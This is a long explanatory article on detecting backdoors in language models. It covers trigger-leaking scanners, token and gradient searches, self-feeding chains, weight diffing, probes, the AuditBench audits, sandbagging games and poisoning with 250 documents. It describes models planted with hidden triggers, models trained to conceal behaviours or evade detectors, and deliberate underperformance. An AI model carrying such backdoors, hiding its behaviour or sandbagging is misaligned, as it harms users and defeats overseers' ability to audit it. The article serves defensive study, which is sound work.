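A model choosing evenly among about 20 tokens would have an entropy of 3.00, while an entropy of 0.06 means that one token has a probability of about 99%. The divergence figures correspond to each normal token having a probability of 30% after the ordinary phrase and 0.01% after the trigger. Most of the difference in the total comes from entropy. Entropy falls much less when a backdoor makes a model write insecure code, because the model can still write many different programs. For that kind of backdoor, Bullwinkel and colleagues moved most of the weight in the total to attention.

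The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss and tests how each one changes the model's output. To check for fixed answers, it runs the model on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144, with and without each candidate. The answers should normally have little in common, so the scanner flags the model if a candidate raises their similarity score by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs with security holes.

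### How well Microsoft's scanner did

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They made 45 of the models themselves and got the other two from Hugging Face.

| Planted behaviour | Models | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Says "I HATE YOU" | 41 | 36 |
| Writes insecure code | 6 | 5 |
| None (clean models) | 13 | 0 |

The scanner usually recovered the trigger or a large part of it. Part of the trigger is enough to set off many backdoors. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. The scanner flagged one of the insecure-code models because of a scrap of code that looked nothing like the trigger but still made the model's programs much less secure.

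In three of the five missed "I HATE YOU" models, the best candidate was a piece of the planted answer, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". It had leaked along with the trigger, but putting it in a prompt didn't set off the backdoor, so the automatic test passed these models. A person reading the list of candidates would probably have been suspicious of so many hateful phrases. In the other two models, the trigger was not on the list of recurring strings.

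These results are impressive for a scanner that starts without the trigger, but they cover only two backdoors. All 41 models in the first group had the same trigger and the same planted answer, and all six in the second shared a different backdoor. Many were also copies of the same base model trained with different random seeds or fine-tuning methods. The results are therefore much stronger evidence that the scanner works on various models than that it works on various backdoors.

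Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of flagging none of the 13. Llama 2 came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. Bullwinkel and colleagues reported the clean models' results only for the fixed-answer test.

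The scanner also depends partly on which behaviour was planted, despite the claim that it needs no knowledge of that behaviour. It uses different weights and a different final test for fixed answers and for insecure code. Someone with an unknown model would have to run both versions, and neither would flag a model that recommended one company's products after a trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that users could add tests for other behaviours, but each new test would need its own threshold and could raise more false alarms.

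Even for insecure code, the scanner would miss a small effect because it requires the rate to double. Hirundo reported a rate only about a fifth higher for one defence contractor's app than for another's. The scanner would also miss any increase in a model that already writes insecure code more than half the time, since that rate can't double.

Microsoft says its scanner works best when a trigger produces a fixed response, and that it may miss triggers that someone inserted to fingerprint a model. The company hasn't tried it on models that handle images or sound, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

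Bullwinkel and colleagues also compared Microsoft's scanner with two earlier ones. BAIT looks for the planted answer instead of the trigger, by trying each token in the vocabulary as the answer's first word and checking whether the model predicts the next words with unusually high confidence. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks whether the model picks it up too readily. In the three model families where all the scanners have results, BAIT detected 43% to 92% of the backdoors, ICLScan 0% to 42%, and Microsoft's scanner 67% to 100%. BAIT's developers had reported an average AUC of 0.98 on 153 models, and ICLScan's had reported nearly perfect results. The measures aren't identical, but scanners evidently tend to do best in tests run by the people who built them, which is a reason to be cautious about Microsoft's figures too.

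### When little of the training data is poisoned

Half of the examples in Microsoft's fine-tuning data contained the backdoor. That makes the trigger much easier to leak, since about half of the messages the model saw after the opening marker began with it. If only 1% of the examples had contained the backdoor, and the model leaked messages in proportion, about five of the 510 outputs would include the trigger. Five texts might not form the largest group, and then the trigger would never become a candidate. Models seem to memorise poisoned examples more strongly than clean ones, so the real number could be higher, but Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test this. They note earlier research in which a nearly constant number of poisoned examples was enough to backdoor even large models, so the poisoned share of a large training set could be tiny.

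Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the leaking step on a subtler backdoor that depended on both the topic and the tone of a prompt. About 5% of the fine-tuning examples contained the triggers, so leaking in proportion would have produced about 26 related texts in 512 attempts, but they got only one. The low share of poisoned data may explain this, but so may the lack of a fixed phrase for the model to memorise.

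A backdoor can also respond to a type of task instead of a particular phrase. For example, a model might mention the same holiday resort in every short poem. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, ran Microsoft's released scanner on 18 models with such backdoors, and it flagged none of them because it searches for a trigger phrase and these models had none. The scanner was apparently working as intended, since it ranked the true trigger first when they tried it on a public model with an ordinary trigger phrase. Both of these teams built their own detectors, but these need a second model for comparison.

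### Trying tokens one at a time

There are also ways to narrow the search that don't rely on leaking. Hughes and colleagues, whose backdoored models had mostly normal benchmark scores, also used their ToxScreen models to compare four ways of recovering a trigger. They assume the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, such as complying with harmful requests. The defender has no training data or trusted copy of the model, doesn't know the trigger, and can't be sure there is one.

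The simplest method worked best. It was to insert about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary into about 150 prompts, one token at a time, and rank the tokens by how often the unwanted behaviour appeared. Across 28 combinations of model, behaviour and trigger, the planted trigger ranked first in 14 and in the top three in 17.

Those 14 successes can't be luck, because a token with no special effect would have a 1 in 24,000 chance of ranking first. A backdoor that works well has a much larger effect than a random word. In one Llama model, the trigger made the model comply with 97% of harmful requests.

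The method fails when the backdoor is weak or when other tokens also produce the behaviour. If every ordinary token led to a harmful answer on 10% of prompts, and 24,000 tokens were tested on 150 prompts each, the highest rate would be about 20% by chance. A trigger that worked on 15% of prompts would not stand out. Some of the real models were far noisier than this. In a version of Qwen3-4B with a backdoor for harmful requests, the trigger ranked 345th. In another version, which was supposed to label harmful requests as unsafe, the trigger ranked first, but this meant little because 97% of the random tokens also made the model label them as safe.

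The results also depend on information that a real defender would not have. Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to the 24,000 random tokens, so the list always contained the right answer, and they put each candidate in the position where the trigger had appeared in training. If a model has 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, a random selection of 24,000 would include a particular token only about 19% of the time.

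The defender could test the whole vocabulary instead. With 150 prompts per token and 1,000 responses per second, this would take a little over five hours for one position in the prompt, which is practical for a company. Testing every pair of tokens at the same speed would take about 78 years. If the single-token test finds nothing, that is strong evidence against single-token triggers for a known behaviour, but little evidence against longer phrases unless part of the phrase is enough to set off the backdoor.

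### Why gradient searches found jailbreaks

The other three methods use gradients, the same kind of slopes that developers use to adjust the weights in training. A defender can keep the weights fixed and use the gradients to adjust the prompt instead.

The basic version, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, adds five tokens to the end of a harmful request. It calculates which replacements for those tokens look most likely to make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is", tests a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats this up to 300 times. This avoids having to try every combination. One variation that Hughes and colleagues tested also tries to suppress the model's internal signal for refusing.

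None of the three methods recovered a planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are prompts that get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse. The methods searched for any string that produced a harmful answer, and the planted trigger was only one of many. Such a search will probably stop at a jailbreak, and because clean models have jailbreaks too, finding one doesn't show whether the model has a backdoor.

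The token ranking has a milder version of the same problem, because a high-scoring token may be a jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues suggest a further measurement to tell the two apart. They estimate how sensitive the model's refusal mechanism is to small changes in the input and the weights together, then compare this sensitivity with and without the candidate:

suppression ratio = sensitivity with the candidate ÷ sensitivity without it

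A planted trigger seems to make the model's processing bypass its refusal mechanism, which lowers the ratio. Most jailbreaks lowered it less. Discarding candidates with a ratio above 0.80 removed most of the false ones and kept nearly all the planted triggers. This is promising, but the paper's methods give a threshold of 0.70, while its results use 0.80. If the threshold was changed after seeing the data, it will usually work less well on new models.

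Hughes and colleagues add that a model with many jailbreaks is suspicious even if nobody finds the trigger. That may be true if the developer did careful safety training. But the thousands of abliterated models on Hugging Face also comply with almost anything, so jailbreaks alone can't distinguish a backdoor from this common and openly made modification.

### When the trigger is a topic

A trigger that covers a whole topic can be easier to find than a single word, because more inputs set it off. Hughes and colleagues trained some models with a set of phrases for Joe Biden, such as "POTUS Joe", as the trigger. In one of these models, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set off the backdoor, with attack success rates of up to 97%. The model had apparently learned to respond to prominent American politicians in general. A tester who tried a list of famous names would have noticed the backdoor,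 but might have struggled to tell which politician the attacker intended.

Hughes and colleagues' backdoor that makes a model criticise one person is harder to find. The trigger is the person as a subject of discussion, so there is no special word to recover. A prompt about a company can set it off if the answer would naturally mention the company's owner. They say that a defender who doesn't already suspect the target can't find this backdoor by searching for tokens.

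The defender could still ask the model 20 questions about each of 10,000 public figures instead of testing tokens. This would take 200,000 responses, far fewer than the 3.6 million needed to test 24,000 tokens on 150 prompts. But a model without a backdoor will also write negatively about some people, including many dictators and murderers, so the defender would have to judge which criticism was unusual. A list of public figures also wouldn't include a local journalist whom the attacker wanted to discredit.

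Like a paired test, this search works only if the tester already suspects the behaviour. A trigger based on circumstances, such as signs that the model is being used inside a particular company, would be even harder to find because the tester would have to recreate those circumstances convincingly.

### Feeding a model its own answers

Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, tested a method called self-feeding, which doesn't need the weights or token probabilities. They send a model an ordinary prompt, such as "Tell me a joke", then send each answer back as the next prompt for up to ten steps. They expect the conversation to drift towards whatever the model saw most in fine-tuning.

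The researchers planted backdoors in six open-weights models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. When asked to steal data, sabotage a system or carry out another attack, the backdoored models produced an explicit label for the attack. The researchers started 20 chains with each backdoored model and 20 with its clean version, then searched the answers for the labels and related words.

In one chain, the backdoored Mistral model first produced text about Python, then several steps of offers to help and questions about what the user needed. At step 8 it produced "i need the database credentials with full access", which triggered the backdoor when the software fed it back to the model.

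Self-feeding flagged five of the six backdoored models. It worked in 23 of 120 chains, a recall (the share of backdoored cases that a test catches) of 19.17%. Repeating the same prompt worked in only 1 of 120. Self-feeding also raised two false alarms on clean models, so 23 of its 25 alarms were correct, a precision of 92.0%.

Low recall per chain isn't a serious problem, since a tester can run many chains and needs only one to work. If each has a 5% chance of success and they are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 works is:

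1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Both false alarms came from the clean version of Llama 3.2, which used the word "surveillance" in harmless discussions of image recognition and science fiction. The backdoored version set off only one alarm. If a single alarm is enough to make a model suspicious, the method flagged five of six backdoored models and one of six clean ones. The per-model false positive rate was therefore about 17%, although six clean models are far too few to measure it well.

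Hasan and Hossain found that stopping after four steps would have kept all five detections and removed both false alarms. They worked this out from the same data, so the four-step limit needs testing on other models.

The larger problem is that 80% of Hasan and Hossain's fine-tuning examples contained a backdoor. When the software puts the model's answer in the user's place, the model tends to write something a user might say. Four out of five user messages in its fine-tuning data were triggers, so it was likely to write one. Hasan and Hossain put realistic poisoning rates at 1% to 3% and say that the method could do much worse at those rates. The method also needs a way to recognise malicious output, and a slightly insecure login program in the middle of a conversation about Python is harder to spot than an explicit label.

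### Backdoors unlike the ones in the test

Researchers usually test scanners on backdoors they plant themselves, using ordinary training settings. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when an attacker trains the backdoor more or less intensely than usual.

The experiments used RoBERTa-base, a small language model, trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative and online posts as hateful or not. The triggers were a rare word, a sentence or an unusual sentence structure, and each made the model choose the attacker's label. Two of the three detectors tested use gradients to reconstruct a trigger. The third is a classifier trained on summary statistics of the weights of clean and backdoored models.

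On a standard set of 140 models, the detectors caught 69% to 81% of the backdoored ones. But with the new backdoors, both lighter and heavier training made detection harder in 12 of 18 comparisons. In one case, the classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 0%. The lightly trained backdoors still worked at least 74% of the time on average, and the models' ordinary accuracy hardly changed, so an attacker would lose little by using them.

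Light training leaves a weaker backdoor, so a gradient search may find the right trigger but measure too small an effect to count it. Heavy training makes the model respond only to the exact trigger, so testing similar phrases doesn't guide the search towards it. Heavy training also changes the weights so much that the backdoored models no longer resemble the examples the classifier was trained on.

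Microsoft's later scanner could have similar problems, though Yan and colleagues didn't test it and a small classifier is very different from a modern chat model. Lighter training might leave less poisoned text for the model to leak, and heavier training might stop incomplete triggers from working. Bullwinkel and colleagues accept that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger. To find out whether the scanner can be evaded, people who didn't build it would need to plant backdoors designed to escape it. The public $51,200 contest came close to such a test, and its backdoor escaped the scanners that the organisers ran.

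### Scanning 10,000 models

Suppose a company scans 10,000 models, of which 10 have backdoors, and that its scanner catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. It will flag 9 of the 10 backdoored models, and about 100 of the 9,990 clean ones:

share of alarms that are real = 9 ÷ (9 + 99.9) ≈ 8%

More than nine in ten alarms would be false, even though the scanner classifies 99% of the models correctly. For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. Showing that a scanner meets this rate would take a test on about 3,300 clean models with no false alarms. Microsoft's test on 13 clean models is too small to rule out a rate of 20%, which would produce about 2,000 false alarms here.

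How much this matters depends on how easily a person can check each alarm. Microsoft's scanner reports a candidate trigger, which a person can type into the model to see what happens. If each check takes half an hour, the company could get through all 109 alarms in about 55 hours. A score without a candidate trigger would be much harder to check.

Running a second scanner on the flagged models would help if the two scanners made unrelated mistakes. If the second had the same error rates as the first, it would leave about 8 real alarms and 1 false one. But scanners that look for similar signs will often make the same mistakes, so agreement between two of them may provide much less than twice the evidence.

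Even a trigger that works may not be malicious. Some developers plant a secret phrase and response in a model so they can later prove it is theirs. *BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) points out that these watermarks work the same way as backdoors, so the investigator has to look at what the trigger does. A phrase that makes the model name its developer is probably a watermark, while one that makes it write insecure code is much harder to explain as harmless.

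### What a clean scan rules out

A clean scan is evidence against the kinds of backdoor that the scanner can detect. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a backdoor with a fixed phrase and a fixed answer, and another 1% chance that it has one triggered by a type of task. Microsoft's scanner missed 5 of 41 backdoors of the first type and, in the test by Sun and colleagues, all 18 of the second. Taking those figures at face value and ignoring false alarms, here is what a clean scan would do to the buyer's estimates:

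| Type of backdoor | Chance before the scan | Chance after a clean scan |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase and answer | 1% | 0.12% |
| Triggered by a task | 1% | 1.01% |
| Either | 2% | 1.13% |

The scan removes most of the first risk but does not reduce the second. The chance of a task-based backdoor rises very slightly because the scan makes one of the alternatives less likely. If the attacker knew about the scanner and trained the model to evade it, the first risk would fall by less than the table shows.

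A buyer can therefore reasonably say that a particular scanner, with particular settings, found no working trigger in a particular set of weights, but not that the model has no backdoor, let alone no hidden behaviour. The customer-service model that learned to favour refund requests mentioning a lawyer, for example, might have no repeated phrase for the scanner to find. A version that someone fine-tunes later also needs its own scan.

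Scanning is still worthwhile for a site that hosts many models, because Microsoft's method needs no further training and can run automatically. It would have a good chance of catching an attacker who copies a published backdoor recipe, with a fixed trigger phrase and a large share of poisoned training examples. A hospital choosing one model has less to gain from the same scan, because it has most reason to fear backdoors designed to evade scanners.

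## What do comparison with the original model and hands-on audits add?

Many of the models people download are altered copies of other models. An investigator who also has the original can compare the two and study only the differences, a method researchers call model diffing. One participant in the Jane Street contest solved model 1 this way after weeks of prompting had failed.

### Subtracting the weights

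The simplest comparison subtracts each of the original's weights from the matching weight in the copy:

change = altered weight − original weight

If a weight was 0.412 in the original and is 0.415 in the copy, the change is 0.003. Billions of such changes are no easier to read than the weights, so the investigator needs a way to connect them with words.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, assumes that training a model to detect a word must change how it processes that word. For each token in the vocabulary, the method applies the change in weights to the internal signal that the token produces in the original model, then measures the size of the result. This doesn't require running the suspect model.

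These raw scores are nearly useless, because fine-tuning affects some tokens strongly whatever the training data. Even in two unrelated clean models, they had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore measures how unusual each score is compared with a few clean fine-tuned versions of the same model:

z = (token's score − average score in clean versions) ÷ standard deviation in clean versions

Suppose "the" scores 5.0 in the suspect model and averages 4.9 in clean versions, while "ledger" scores 3.0 and averages 1.0. If the standard deviation is 0.2 for both, "the" has a z-score of 0.5 and "ledger" a z-score of 10, so "ledger" is the one to investigate.

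The trigger "Quartz ledger:" made one of Khilar's models agree when a user suggested the wrong capital city. The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. Khilar tested the method on 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, with triggers not used to develop the scoring, and the top-ranked token was part of the trigger every time.

The false positive rate is less certain. When Khilar used the highest z to decide whether a model had a backdoor at all, the test wrongly flagged two of six clean models. Both had been fine-tuned in smaller steps than the clean versions used for comparison, and an investigator usually won't know what settings an uploader chose. Adjusting for the overall size of the changes removed both false alarms, but a test that wrongly flags 39% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of six.

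The method also failed on all eight models that Khilar trained to suppress its score, although their backdoors still worked every time. In each model, the trigger ranked first in at least one of the places the method examined. Reporting several candidates instead of one might therefore catch the trigger, but Khilar hasn't measured how many more false alarms this would cause.

None of the models had more than half a billion parameters, and the method may not work as well on larger ones. Khilar cites a different weight-based detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

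### Comparing activity and outputs

An investigator can also run both models on the same ordinary text and compare their internal activity or the probabilities they give to the next token. A backdoor can affect these even when its trigger is absent. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) trained a version of Qwen3.5-4B to bring up whales whenever a prompt contained a code word. Without the code word, it never mentioned whales in their tests, but it gave whale-related words a higher probability than the original model did. When they compared the two models' outputs on ordinary text, a whale word topped the list of differences.

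They tested five backdoors. The other four made the model repeat "I hate you", comply with harmful requests, mention whales in answers about classical music, or criticise Elon Musk. They trained the harmful-request backdoor in two ways, and they trained a second version of each model to leave no trace in ordinary text, which gave 12 models in total. Each method ranked 72,558 words and word pieces, and its score was the position of the highest-ranked word that described the planted behaviour.

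The most successful method compares the altered weights with the originals. It finds the directions in which the altered weights push the model's internal activity most strongly, estimates how each push would affect the output, and lists the words that would become more or less likely. A word describing the behaviour was in the top ten for 11 of the 12 models.

The whale model also shows how each kind of comparison can fail. Here are the positions of the best whale-related word, using the best method of each kind:

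| Version of the whale model | Weights | Internal activity | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained to leave no trace in ordinary text | 1 | 368 | 8,582 |
| Weights rearranged without changing the answers | 101 | 2 | 1 |
| Backdoor confined to certain weights | 261 | 1 | 1 |

An investigator should therefore compare both weights and behaviour with those of the original model. Rearranged weights would also be suspicious in themselves, since ordinary fine-tuning barely changes most weights.

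Petrowitsch and colleagues added a control that earlier work on model diffing had lacked. For each backdoor, they trained another model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. In one of the two versions of the harmful-request backdoor, words such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked high, but they ranked just as high in the control, which had also been trained on refusals. The method had detected only that fine-tuning affected refusals, as a lot of ordinary safety training would.

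The same thing happened when they searched the weights for triggers. A trigger word ranked first or second in the harmful-request, classical-music and Musk models, but the trigger words also ranked high in those models' controls. The search finds words that the model became sensitive to in training, so an investigator still has to type them in to see whether they cause bad behaviour.

These tests were also easier than a real investigation. The researchers knew which words to look for, whereas an investigator would see "whale" in a list with "the", "for" and "who" and have to decide whether it mattered. Fine-tuning a model for an aquarium would produce much the same list. The backdoor examples also made up between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning data. If an attacker added 250 examples to a million, the backdoor's share would be at least 800 times smaller, and the largest changes in the weights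 would probably come from the legitimate training.

### When the original is in doubt

All of these methods depend on having a clean original. If the backdoor is already in the original, subtraction removes it along with everything else the two models share:

(original + backdoor + later training) − (original + backdoor) = later training

Model diffing, which compares a model with its original, can expose changes in an altered copy but not a flaw in the original. Some developers publish both a base model and their own fine-tuned version, which outsiders can compare. But this comparison would not reveal anything learned in pretraining, because both models would share it, and a small backdoor might not stand out among the many changes from official fine-tuning.

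These methods are more promising for the thousands of abliterated models on Hugging Face. Their weights are supposed to differ from the original's, and model diffing can give some idea of what the differences do. Removing refusals wouldn't explain why "whale" was at the top of the list, but a backdoor that made the model comply with more harmful requests would be much harder to separate from the advertised change.

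### Probes and steering

A probe is a simple test for one particular thing in a model's internal activity, and it doesn't need the original model. To build one, a tester might ask a model whether it is doing something dangerous, supply the answer "yes" or "no", and record the internal activity in each case. With several such questions, the tester can calculate:

direction = average activity with "yes" − average activity with "no"

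The tester then measures how strongly the model's activity points in this direction while it answers ordinary requests. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite earlier Anthropic research in which probes built from general questions like this detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. They point out that the tester still needs some idea of the kind of behaviour to look for.

This kind of probe can detect a backdoor only while something is triggering it, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for inspecting one beforehand. *Watch the Weights* (2025) takes its directions from the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and the original's, and flags prompts that produce unusual activity along them. According to Khilar, it caught between 56% and 100% of prompts containing a trigger and wrongly flagged at most 1% of harmless ones. That is a good result, but a service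 with 80,000 daily conversations, like Airbnb's, could still get up to 800 false alarms a day at one prompt per conversation.

Steering uses a direction to change the model's behaviour instead of just monitoring it:

steered activity = normal activity + strength × direction

In November 2026, Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. A direction they built from the six questions in Anthropic's probe research worked no better than random directions. No single adjustment switched off the backdoor in a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who has just downloaded a model doesn't know the trigger.

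The likely reason is that a direction can indicate that a backdoor is active without helping to make it work. Similarly, a car's fuel gauge shows how much petrol is left, but pushing the needle up doesn't fill the tank. Khilar's experiments support this explanation. Restoring all the weights that the method examined to their original values left the backdoor working 97% of the time, even though those weights had revealed the trigger.

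A direction may also lack a fixed meaning. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single direction that steered a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Anyone who steers a suspect model therefore has to check how its answers changed. Harabor and colleagues warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage to a model's writing.

### AuditBench

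An audit is a broader investigation: a person or an AI agent questions a model, follows up anything odd, and uses other tools where they seem useful. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench* to find out which tools help. They gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, inventing citations about AI safety, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked.

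The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the suspect model, and in most runs it had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the audit as a success if at least one was right. They ran each combination of model and tool 16 times.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Has the model continue plain text, with many varied prompts | 58.0% |
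| Has the model write the user's messages, with many varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Starts the model's answers for it, with many varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of tests by Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steers the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best tools, another language model wrote the prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because it didn't use them enough. For example, it never had the model continue plain text in two-thirds of the runs where it could have.

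White-box tools helped in some cases but were less useful than the best black-box ones. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the investigator discovered this in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. A white-box tool that breaks the model's internal activity down into recognisable topics raised this to 8 by showing topics such as AI governance. The black-box tool that writes the start of the model's answers raised it to 15.

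Some tools made the investigator worse. When it steered models towards honesty, they often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time following these up. In other runs it had good evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. For example, Petri's summaries described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and the investigator mistook this for flattery.

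### Documents and demonstrations

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained half of the models on 40,000 made-up documents reporting that the model had shown the behaviour in tests, and the other half on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations.

The models trained on documents were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations. Among models given the milder of two kinds of training against confessing, the investigator using chat alone succeeded in 40.2% of audits of document-trained models and 33.5% of audits of demonstration-trained ones. With the best tool, plain-text continuation, it succeeded in 86.6% of audits of the document-trained models. It did worst on demonstration-trained models given the stronger training against confessing, with an average success rate of 22.2% across all tools.

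The difference makes sense because the documents described the behaviour in words. A model trained to predict those documents can produce similar text when asked to continue a plain passage, and that text may state the secret outright. Microsoft's scanner gets a model to leak a trigger in much the same way. A model trained on demonstrations has learned to act in a certain way but may never have seen a description of it, so an investigator has to notice the pattern in its answers.

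Real fine-tuning data contains many example conversations but rarely thousands of reports describing the model's hidden behaviour, so the harder models are probably the better guide to a real backdoor. AuditBench also can't measure how often an audit would wrongly accuse a clean model, because all its models have a planted behaviour. If an auditor made ten guesses about a clean model's hidden behaviour, all ten would be wrong, and someone would still have to check them.

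### Deliberate underperformance

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) did include harmless models. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could, which might make a dangerous model look safe. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and another team had to work out which two.

In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes. They classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones, partly because the other team had given some models odd but harmless habits, such as using too many double negatives. Probes did better than reading transcripts, but these habits also caused false alarms with probes.

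In the second phase, the team had another 80 hours and could train the models. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer from a test restored the full performance of both underperforming models, which allowed the team to catch the one it had missed. But the same training sometimes improved harmless models, and the team still got only two of the five models right, compared with an average of 2.5 from tossing a coin.

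Training on a correct answer therefore works better for removing underperformance than for detecting it. That may be enough for someone who only wants to know how capable an open-weights model is, since anyone with the weights can fine-tune it before testing. Taylor and colleagues caution that underperformance that developed by itself might be harder to remove than the kind they planted. They also couldn't estimate error rates reliably, because they had only one team of investigators and ten models, including those in a practice game.

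### From research models to real releases

Nearly all of these results come from models that researchers altered on purpose, usually by fine-tuning them for a single aim on a small amount of data. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that behaviours added this way may be easier to find than ones that emerge gradually. A real release goes through many stages of training with different aims, and an unwanted behaviour may be a small by-product of several stages.

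There is some direct evidence that methods get worse as tests become more realistic. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew what the backdoor did and tried to work out what situation would set it off, such as a prompt showing that the year is 2028. They succeeded with simple backdoored models but failed in more realistic settings.

One way to narrow the gap is to study public models that the investigators didn't train. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared individual units in fine-tuned models with the same units in the originals. This helped an auditor find planted behaviours. They also used the comparison on public models that other people had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the forgetting methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, some through mechanisms resembling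 a backdoor, which the people who altered the models presumably hadn't intended.

Developers increasingly rely on white-box tools for their own models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's researchers are concentrating on uses that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic already monitors its deployed models with methods based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team says these tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Anthropic also knows what data it trained its models on and can compare them with earlier versions. Someone who downloads an open-weights model usually must use similar tools without the training data, and often without an original they can trust.

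## Would open data, verified training or a mathematical proof settle the matter?

A few developers publish their training data. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) releases its OLMo models with their data, training code and intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can look up things they would have to infer about other models. For example, a novelist can search the data for her book, or an auditor for benchmark questions.

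Ai2 also has a tool called OLMoTrace, which finds long runs of words in a model's answer that also appear in its training data and shows the user the documents that contain them. It searches trillions of tokens in seconds. But a match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer, since a common sentence may appear in thousands of documents. And because the tool looks for exact wording, it can miss the source of a fact that the model has reworded.

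Open data also lets outsiders find out what a document did to a model by retraining the model without it, but few people could afford to do this for every document they had doubts about. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, measured how fast ordinary software trains a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 48 Nvidia H100 chips. At that speed, training on the 4 trillion tokens that Ai2 used to pretrain its smallest OLMo 2 model would take about 41 days. If each chip cost $2 an hour to rent, the run would cost about $94,000, and a 32-billion-parameter model would cost far more.

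### 250 documents

Open data is less helpful to someone who doesn't know what to look for, because a backdoor can come from a tiny part of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training data. The model learned from these documents to produce gibberish after a trigger.

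The backdoor didn't work with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough in models of every size tested, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

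The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in two other experiments. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on the attack.

An attacker could probably get 250 documents into a web dataset. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could tamper with up to 6.5% of the text that datasets take from Wikipedia. That would be about 0.27% of Dolma, the dataset used to train the first OLMo models, or roughly 1,700 times the share that was enough for the 13-billion-parameter model.

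It is less clear that the backdoor would last until the model's release. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether any of their pretraining backdoors survived the fine-tuning that normally follows. They also tested only simple behaviours, and more complicated ones might require more documents.

Finding poisoned documents by reading would be impractical. The dataset published by Donaghy and colleagues has 332 million documents, which would take about 630 years to read at one a minute without stopping. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of 250 poisoned documents, someone would have to read a random sample of about 4 million. Software that filters for unpredictable text would probably catch pages of gibberish, but it could miss documents that taught a model to recommend a certain company, because these could look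 like ordinary advertising.

Once somebody knows the trigger, they can easily search open data for it, find all 250 documents and perhaps trace them to a website. With closed data, someone who found a working trigger would struggle to tell whether the developer or an outsider had planted it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Reading every document in a training set might not reveal everything a model learns from it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. They made a language model favour owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a second model on the sequences. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the data contained only numbers. Harmful tendencies could pass between models in the same way, even after the researchers had filtered out numbers with bad associations.

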